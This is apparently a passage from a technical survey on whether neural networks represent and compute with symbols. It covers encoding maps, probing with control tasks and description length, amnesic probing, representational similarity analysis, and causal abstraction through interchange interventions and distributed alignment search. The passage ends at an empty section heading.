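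If the mapping can be chosen freely, the developer of a neural-symbolic system can't learn from the encoding what the states mean, as they had hoped to. They have to know what the states track in the world before choosing the mapping. A proof can then show that the correctly interpreted states obey the rules, but whether the interpretation is correct remains an empirical question, with all the difficulties of labels and rival meanings. Showing that a state carries information about something doesn't settle that question. In the weakest sense of representation that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, any state that varies with something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

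Nicholas Shea (2018) ties representation to benefit: the computation has to help the organism to achieve something. d'Avila Garcez and Odense find this argument of particular interest, because an encoding can help a network to learn its data. Under an idealised assumption, they calculate how much. Let $L$ be the training data written as a knowledge base, $L'$ the added rules, and $P_L(M)$ the probability that training on $L$ ends in interpretation $M$. If adding $L'$ only removes the interpretations that violate it, then the correct interpretation becomes more likely:

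$$P_{L \cup L'}(M_{true}) = \frac{P_L(M_{true})}{P_L(M \models L')}.$$

For example, if training on the data alone finds the correct interpretation 10% of the time and satisfies the rules 40% of the time, adding the rules raises the chance of finding it to 25%. d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that the assumption may fail, since new rules can change training unpredictably.

Judging what a network represents by whether adding a rule brings a benefit gives the wrong answer in two cases. If every interpretation that fits the data already satisfies the rule, adding it brings no benefit, but the trained network may still represent it. A reasoning shortcut brings the same benefit in training as the intended concepts, so a criterion based on success at the task cannot rule it out.

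### Restricting the encoding map

Odense and d'Avila Garcez respond to the triviality problem by limiting which maps are permitted. The strictest common limit identifies each atom with one neuron. In the hand-wired network, the three atoms have eight interpretations, which form 255 non-empty sets, each corresponding to a consistent theory. An unrestricted map can make the network encode any of these theories. With one neuron per atom, and 0 and 1 standing for different truth values, only six remain, because any one of the three atoms can be the odd one out, and it can be either false or true. The intended theory is one of the six, but the restriction does not determine which one.

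The published definition is also slightly looser than the examples. In the 2022 version, every interpretation assigned to a state must agree with the neurons, but the map doesn't have to include every interpretation that agrees. A map could therefore keep only the interpretations in which a fourth atom, D, is true, and under this definition the network would encode D without a neuron for it. Requiring the map to include all the agreeing interpretations would rule this out.

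Distributed maps can tie the logic to data. In image classification, the objects of the logic are the possible input images, so we can check what the map implies about particular images against their labels. This connection to data does more to prevent arbitrary maps than the map's mathematical form does, but it has the same limits as label tests.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also suggest that the mapping be continuous, so that small changes in a network's state correspond to small changes in its interpretation. Continuity alone does not exclude any of the trivial encodings. A map that assigns the models of $L$ to every state is constant, and therefore continuous.

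In November 2025, d'Avila Garcez and Odense wrote that nobody had yet produced general conditions under which an encoding map is relevant to a dataset. The 2026 test of independent outputs does not supply them. It rules out walls, but it does not determine which maps are relevant for a network that responds to its inputs.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

A different approach is to ask what makes an internal state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. They are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary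 and sufficient conditions.

Suppose a language network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, this explanation requires activations that normally carry information about parts of speech. Removing only that information must make the network's grammatical judgments worse. In this case, the activations must also cause the rest of the network to process the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

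An arbitrary encoding leaves no possibility of error. If a digit reader reports every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1, we can swap the two names in the map and call the reader correct. Anyone who adjusts the map after seeing the network's states can always do this, so agreement under that map is not evidence that the network got anything right. Information in the strict sense doesn't allow error either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

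Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, which requires misrepresentation to explain failure as correct representation explains success. Yetman objects that whether a system succeeds or fails also depends on how it uses the representation. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down relative to the compass will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

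The examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. They don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, and the highway driver's map is itself a misrepresentation. Yetman has a stronger argument against defining representation relative to one task, as Harding does. A map of Toronto should help explain how a person can find any address, not only how they get from one station to one shop. Similarly, a representation of "red light" should help explain more than one task, since engineers may want to reuse it under an ambulance's rules.

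Writers also disagree about who sets the standard for error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just as a mismatch in an observer's judgment. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argues that mutual information cannot supply such a standard. A language network whose internal state seems to misrepresent the world may still predict the next word well, and by that standard it has made no mistake. The disagreement matters a great deal for the question of whether a network has a mind, but less for a neural-symbolic system, because its designers set the standard themselves.

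The hand-wired network fails Harding's criteria because it always settles in the same state, so that state carries no information about anything outside the network, even though the proof that it encodes the network's program is correct. An extractor with a reasoning shortcut may meet them. Suppose the four traffic situations are equally common and "red light" switches on for either a red light or a pedestrian. This output carries 0.31 bits of information about red lights, out of a possible 1. The reasoner uses the output for every decision, and the output is wrong whenever a pedestrian appears without a red light. If 0.31 bits is enough, the output meets all three criteria for representing red lights.

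By symmetry, the output carries just as much information about pedestrians. It carries 0.81 bits about whether there is any reason to stop, which is all there is to know about that. Comparing the three amounts identifies "reason to stop" as the best description of what the output tracks, but only if someone has included it among the candidates.

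## Does reading a symbol from the activations show that the network represents it?

A concept extractor has an output named "red light", so we can compare that output with the images to work out what it tracks. A network trained with the Semantic Loss may base its decision on an earlier hidden state. Nobody knows in advance which neurons in that state carry the concept, if any do. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations.

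To probe for "red light", a researcher runs the network on images labelled by whether they contain a red light and records the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a probe, which is a separate classifier, to predict the labels from the activations for some of the images and tests it on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network with one or two hidden layers.

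High accuracy on the test images shows that the activations contain information about red lights, or about something that accompanies them, in a form that this kind of probe can extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this as a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $T$ is the concept, $R$ the activations, $H(T)$ the uncertainty about the concept and $H_q(T \mid R)$ the probe's average loss in bits. If half the images show a red light, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about red lights.

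That result is weaker than it sounds, because processing can't add information, so the camera image already contains everything that any later layer can have about red lights. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that the activations of BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A positive result is therefore interesting only if the network has made the concept easier to extract. Two gaps in the evidence remain, because a powerful probe may compute the concept on its own, and the network may never use what the probe finds.

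### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed the first gap with an experiment on ELMo, a language network whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

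| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the large one can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

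Random labels must preserve any shortcut the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position the same. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

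Critics have questioned what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% accuracy on random tags, and argues that the probe itself may not be the reason. The activations encode which word they belong to, which makes the random tags easier to learn. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between extracting a concept and learning the task. They recommend the most accurate probe because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations contain about the concept. That is the right choice for measuring information, but by their own argument the raw sentence contains just as much. Ease of extraction therefore matters for claims about what the network has done with its input.

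The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) overstates what high selectivity shows when it takes it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. Random labels test only whether a probe can memorise, but a probe can also combine separate pieces of information. If one neuron carries "pedestrian" and another carries "red light", a linear probe can read "reason to stop" perfectly by adding the two, even if the network never combines them.

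### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length in bits is

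$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(j)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the size of the first block, $B$ the number of blocks, and $q_b(j)$ the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. The message is short if a probe can learn the labels from little data.

On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings (the fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that a language network starts from), the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. There were about 950,000 labels, so each real tag took 0.1 bits, compared with 5.5 bits without compression. Accuracy can mislead, as it did on the embedding layer, where the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), even though the random tags needed a message almost twice as long. Of ten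 probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter messages for the real tags.

A second version of the method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. For the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

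Untrained networks provide another baseline. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% in the trained network and 91.3% from the embeddings alone. Most of the improvement over the embeddings therefore didn't depend on training the upper layers, presumably because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. Message length differed more between the two networks, at 192 kilobits for the trained one and 294 for the random one.

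### Decodable but not needed

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets in which a concept could not help the network do its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the three answers. They trained a second set of networks on the same number of pairs of mixed tense. They then probed both sets of networks for tense on new sentences, using different verbs to train and test the probe.

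In one of their networks, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on whether the subject was singular or plural was 78.8% and 79.5%, and for the object it was 75.5% and 76.1%. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the network started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

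The filter for tense agreed with the probing labels on only 89% of sentences, so some variation in tense probably remained in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings. Although the c was irrelevant to the task, a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. A hidden state from which we can read "red light" may likewise contain information from the image that no later computation depends on.

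### Removing the concept

If a network uses a concept, removing that concept from its activations should affect its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

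Any large change to the activations might lower accuracy, so one control deletes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the network the correct labels for the deleted property and retrains its last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. The table gives percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted, before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
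|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can identify the starts of phrases from BERT's activations with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information does not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information at an earlier stage. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

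In the experiment shown in the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting. BERT was trained with that word hidden, and the result for phrases is less clear in that setting. Removing information about phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. For phrase ends, the drops were 1.5 and 0.4 points. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries in the task it was trained for.

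The removal method is also crude. For the 45-class tags, it deleted 585 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six experiments. In two of them, including the 45-class tags, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. They then tried two more precise methods, which delete about one direction per class. Removing the 12-class tags lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% with one method and to 90.2% with the other, while random deletions had almost no effect. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is 4 to 7 points instead of 32. They did not repeat the phrase experiments, because the original data were unavailable.

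Removing all linear information about a concept can leave nonlinear information about it behind. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports this in networks that process atomic structures. After all linear information about chemical composition was removed, a linear probe couldn't predict average atomic mass, but a nonlinear method still explained 68% to 95% of its variation. If a network's behaviour doesn't change after a linear removal, the network may be using the nonlinear information that remains.

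The network also need not use the same directions as the probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and found that those most aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the network's behaviour. They conclude that only intervention can distinguish these two kinds of feature. Deletion is one such intervention. A more specific one replaces the concept's value with another, as an interchange intervention does.

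### Comparing whole structures

A probe predicts simple labels, so it is awkward to use on structures such as syntax trees. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008 to study brain activity. The researcher calculates how similar the network's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for the symbolic structures, and then correlates the two sets of similarities, without having to match neurons to symbols.

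For syntax trees, they measured similarity with a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree for "the apple" has six fragments. Four are versions of the rule that a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, with neither word, only "the", only "apple" or both words filled in. The other two are the individual words with their labels. The tree for "the pear" shares the three fragments that don't contain "apple". Dividing 3 by the geometric mean of the two trees' own fragment counts, √(6 × 6), gives a similarity of 0.5. Researchers can also give larger fragments less weight.

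Chrupała and Alishahi first tested the method on an artificial arithmetic language, where the meaning of every expression is known. Each operation keeps only the last digit, so ((6+2)−(3+7)) becomes 8 − 0 = 8. They trained one network to output the value of an expression, another to output the depth of its tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with the operators first. The table gives the RSA correlations, with larger tree fragments given less weight.

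| Network's task | With values | With tree depth | With tree kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Value | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tree depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Operators first | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Each structure correlates best with the network whose task requires it most directly. The network that computes values has almost no correlation with the trees, although the correct value depends on the brackets. The comparison used its state after the last symbol, when information about the brackets may no longer be needed. The untrained network is again an important baseline, because a linear probe predicted tree depth from it with a correlation of 0.80, higher than the 0.70 for the network trained on values.

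For English sentences, the correlation between BERT's best layer and the syntax trees was 0.32, compared with 0.14 for an untrained BERT. For another network, InferSent, training raised the correlation only from 0.24 to 0.30. Word counts alone gave 0.18.

RSA gives most weight to whatever causes the most variation in the activations, which may not be what matters most to the computation. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to classify both a simple and a complicated feature of the same input perfectly. The simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last hidden layer and the complicated one for about 5%. In RSA, the network looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple feature and very different from those trained only on the complicated one. Even networks trained on the same complicated feature didn't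 look particularly similar to one another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), an analysis of deep linear networks, concludes that RSA reliably reflects shared function only when the type of solution allows just one pattern of similarities.

### When a probe finds nothing

A low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent, because the score is a lower bound on how much can be decoded. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. The two values determine whether the concept is present, but no linear probe can get more than three of the four cases right. A probe with a hidden layer can get all four, and so can the later layers of the network. Real networks also encode some information nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntax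 more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

Always using a nonlinear probe doesn't solve the problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that an unrestricted nonlinear probe can produce a positive result through its own power, which is the first gap again. Nonlinear probes also need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) used probes to look for social bias in language networks, with 300 examples at a time. Linear probes detected it in 69 of 72 settings, while two kinds of nonlinear probe detected it in only 46 and 53.

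*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared decoding with intervention in six language networks on 12 tasks. The intervention added a function vector, a pattern of activation that makes a network carry out a particular task. In ten of the 72 combinations of network and task, the vector worked but two simple decoding methods could not find the answer in the activations. A nonlinear probe found it in five of these ten. In one of those five, the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% on a control task with random labels. In the other five, every decoder failed, although the vector produced the right answer 46% to 90% of the time. The vector may specify the task without containing the answer, so these cases don't prove that the activations contained an answer the decoders missed. They do show that activations can control behaviour even when none of the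 decoders tested can read the result from them.

Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case given by Lampinen and colleagues, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the result depends on numbers that no ordinary probe could read. A network could therefore use information even if a probe for it does no better than chance, contrary to what Elazar and colleagues say. A probe's failure is most informative when the probe is at least as powerful as the part of the network that follows the probed layer, has enough training data, and succeeds on another layer known to contain the concept.

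Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative result from removing a concept can be more informative than a positive result. If engineers remove "red light" from a layer so thoroughly that even nonlinear probes can't recover it, and the car still stops at every red light, the network doesn't need the concept at that layer. It may be responding to the brake lights of the cars ahead instead.

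## Do interventions show that the network computes with the symbol?

Deleting "red light" from a network's activations can show that the network needs the information, but not how it uses it. A symbolic account also predicts the use. If a network decides by the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", then switching on only the state that carries "red light" should turn "go" into "stop" on an empty road, and should make no difference when a pedestrian is already there. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such predictions hold. It treats the network and a hypothesised algorithm as two systems of causes and effects, and compares whether matching changes to the two have matching results.

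### Swapping part of one run into another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first and then add z. To test this, we write the algorithm as a graph in which x and y feed a variable S, equal to x + y, and S and z feed the output. We then pick a group of neurons, L, that might hold S. Matching parts of the network to variables in this way is called alignment.

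An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). We run the network on the source and record the activations in L. Then we run it on the base, but replace the activations in L with the recorded ones before the rest of the network runs. We make the same swap in the algorithm, where S takes the value 9 from the source and z stays at 3, so the answer is 12. The network passes if it also outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect, 9 would suggest that L carries only one of x and y, and 15 would suggest that it carries z as well. But the network could also output 12 if L held x and y separately, without having added them. Unlike a probe, a swap detects only information that the rest of the network uses.

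The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap, for every variable and every combination of inputs. Networks rarely manage this, so researchers report the share of swaps that agree, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For one variable $V$ it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2} \sum_{b,s \in I} \mathbb{1}\{\, N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\},$$

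where $I$ is the set of inputs and $\Pi(V)$ the part of the network aligned with $V$. $N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ when that part takes its value from source $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same change. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

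The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of inputs and the number of variables replaced at once. Four objects with three possible shapes each make 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 pairs of inputs for replacing one variable, and 531,441 combinations for replacing two variables from two different sources. With images or sentences, researchers can only test a sample of the swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works on statistical guarantees for such samples.

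### Right on every input, wrong after a swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "and": it should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Writing the inputs as 1 and 0, its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero.

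| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct. The algorithm copies the first input into a variable $V_1$ and the second into a variable $V_2$, then outputs true if both are true. The natural alignment matches $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$.

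One swap of $h_1$ fails when the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, false". In the algorithm, $V_1$ becomes true and $V_2$ already is, so the answer is "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". Two more swaps of $h_1$ fail because the total is exactly zero, and three swaps of $h_2$ fail in the same way. With two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs each, 6 of the 32 swaps fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Each neuron's value also depends slightly on the other input, and the network needs those small contributions to pass the threshold. Neither neuron plays the role of its variable in the algorithm, even though the network answers every original input correctly.

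A score of 81.25% is also only slightly better than the 75% that would result from swapping neurons that had no effect, since most swaps don't change the algorithm's answer. Only eight of the 32 swaps should change it, and the network gets four of those right.

Swaps also detect the mistake in the driving extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights. Suppose its two outputs are hidden neurons in a network that stops if either is on. The base is an empty road, the source has a pedestrian but no red light, and the "red light" neuron is swapped. The algorithm outputs "go" because the source contains no red light, but the network stops. Over the four situations, 8 of 32 swaps fail, so the IIA is 75%, again no better than if the swaps had no effect. The swaps detect the mistake because the algorithm takes its value of "red light" from what is on the road, so someone has to supply the correct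 concepts for every test image.

### Meanings spread over many neurons

So far each variable has had its own neurons. Trained networks seldom work like that, because one neuron usually contributes to several concepts and one concept is a pattern across many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a second network for "and":

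$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

with the answer "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. With one neuron per variable, two of the 32 swaps fail. If the base is "false, true" and the source "true, true", for instance, swapping $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8, which is negative, although the algorithm's answer is "true".

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives $y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ and $y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$, which equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we swap $y_1$ instead of $h_1$, rotate the result forward again and let the network continue, the output matches the algorithm's after every swap. Since the network hasn't changed, the earlier failures came from the assumption that each variable is stored in one neuron.

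Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. For a base state $h_b$ and a source state $h_s$, DAS computes

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(M \circ R h_s + (1 - M) \circ R h_b\big),$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $M$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which rotated coordinates to take from the source (∘ multiplies entry by entry). The network continues from $h'$. If its answer differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts $R$, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers still use the method; *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for one, (2026) applies it to the way the language network Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

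DAS trains its map to make the swaps succeed, so success on the training pairs partly reflects that training, and a fair test uses new pairs. The edits in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) avoid this problem because they follow from a formula fitted to the activations beforehand. The kind of map also matters, because the more freedom it has, the weaker a perfect score is as evidence that the network computes with the symbol. No rotation makes every swap succeed in the first "and" network, but a linear map that also stretches and shears can recover both inputs from its two neurons, which raises IIA from 81.25% to 100%. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns non-linear maps, which have even more freedom.

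### Equality of equalities

The main test of DAS in the 2023 paper used a task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. So AABB and ABCD are true, and ABCC is false. Each object was a list of random numbers, and a three-layer network learned to answer perfectly, even for objects it had never seen.

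Several algorithms solve this task. One computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. Another computes only whether w = x and does the rest in the last step. A third only stores w. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50. The middle column comes from a search over groups of neighbouring neurons, and the last column comes from the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one.

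| Algorithm's variables | DAS | Neuron groups | Closest without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A search restricted to whole neurons would have rejected the correct account. The second algorithm's high score doesn't conflict with the first, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. By the third layer, the scores for both equalities had dropped to about chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two equalities.

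These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to fit the rotation, so DAS might be able to find an alignment in any network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers of the input. The perfect score came from a layer of only 16 neurons, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the search.

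They also tested whether the "w = x" part of the network held an equality or just the two values w and x. They used a second rotation to look for the identity of w inside that part, and it scored 0.51, no better than chance. A BERT network trained on sentence pairs gave the opposite result. Its task depended on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "vehicle", and DAS found a part of layer 9 that matched a variable for this relation with an IIA of 1.00. But that part split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, which is why the first test gave a perfect score.

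### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language network with 7 billion weights. They used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They told Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time without any training on the task.

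Suppose the base has limits of 2.00 and 6.00 dollars and a price of 1.00, so that the answer is "no". The source has limits of 3.00 and 7.00 and a price of 5.00. If Alpaca has a variable for "the price is above the lower limit", then swapping it should turn the answer into "yes", because 1.00 is already below the base's upper limit. The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

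| Algorithm's variables | Best IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price above the lower limit; price below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two are clearly better, though each figure is the highest over all the layers and word positions the researchers tried. (IIA can exceed the 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.)

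The result is convincing because the alignments transferred well to new settings, which is much stronger evidence than a score on the original task alone. An alignment learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The two-limit alignment scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The same search on a network of the same design with random weights reached 69% in places, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, but fell to 0% on every transfer test.

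### Algorithms that fit some of the inputs

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that an algorithm is roughly right for every input, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Researchers have recently started to distinguish these cases.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language network, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network stored the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no algorithm that starts by adding two of the numbers fitted perfectly, although starting with the first two fitted better than starting with any other pair. An algorithm with a single variable, which holds the total and is copied to the output, had an IIA of 100% at every layer. It fits however the network adds the numbers, because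 it doesn't specify any intermediate steps. Comparing algorithms by IIA alone therefore favours the one that specifies the least about the computation.

Their remedy is to assign different inputs to different algorithms and report how many inputs get an algorithm with real content. A second task, on expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", had 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 100%, one pair of algorithms covered 88% of them, and neither algorithm alone covered half. But the procedure groups inputs by which swaps succeed, so the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common.

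In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three is true half the time. They found a place in layer 7 that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They then collected a group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs could swap successfully in both directions, and looked for what those inputs shared. In nearly all of them, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the final answer was the same as o₃. The place in layer 7 therefore seems to carry o₃ rather than the final answer.

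A calculation supports this reading. If the swap transfers only o₃, it gives the wrong answer when o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" differs between the two inputs. That happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8, or about 0.19, so the predicted IIA is 0.81. When Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. They also trained classifiers that could predict which group a new input belonged to, so the division isn't an accident of the sample.

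### Training a network to follow an algorithm

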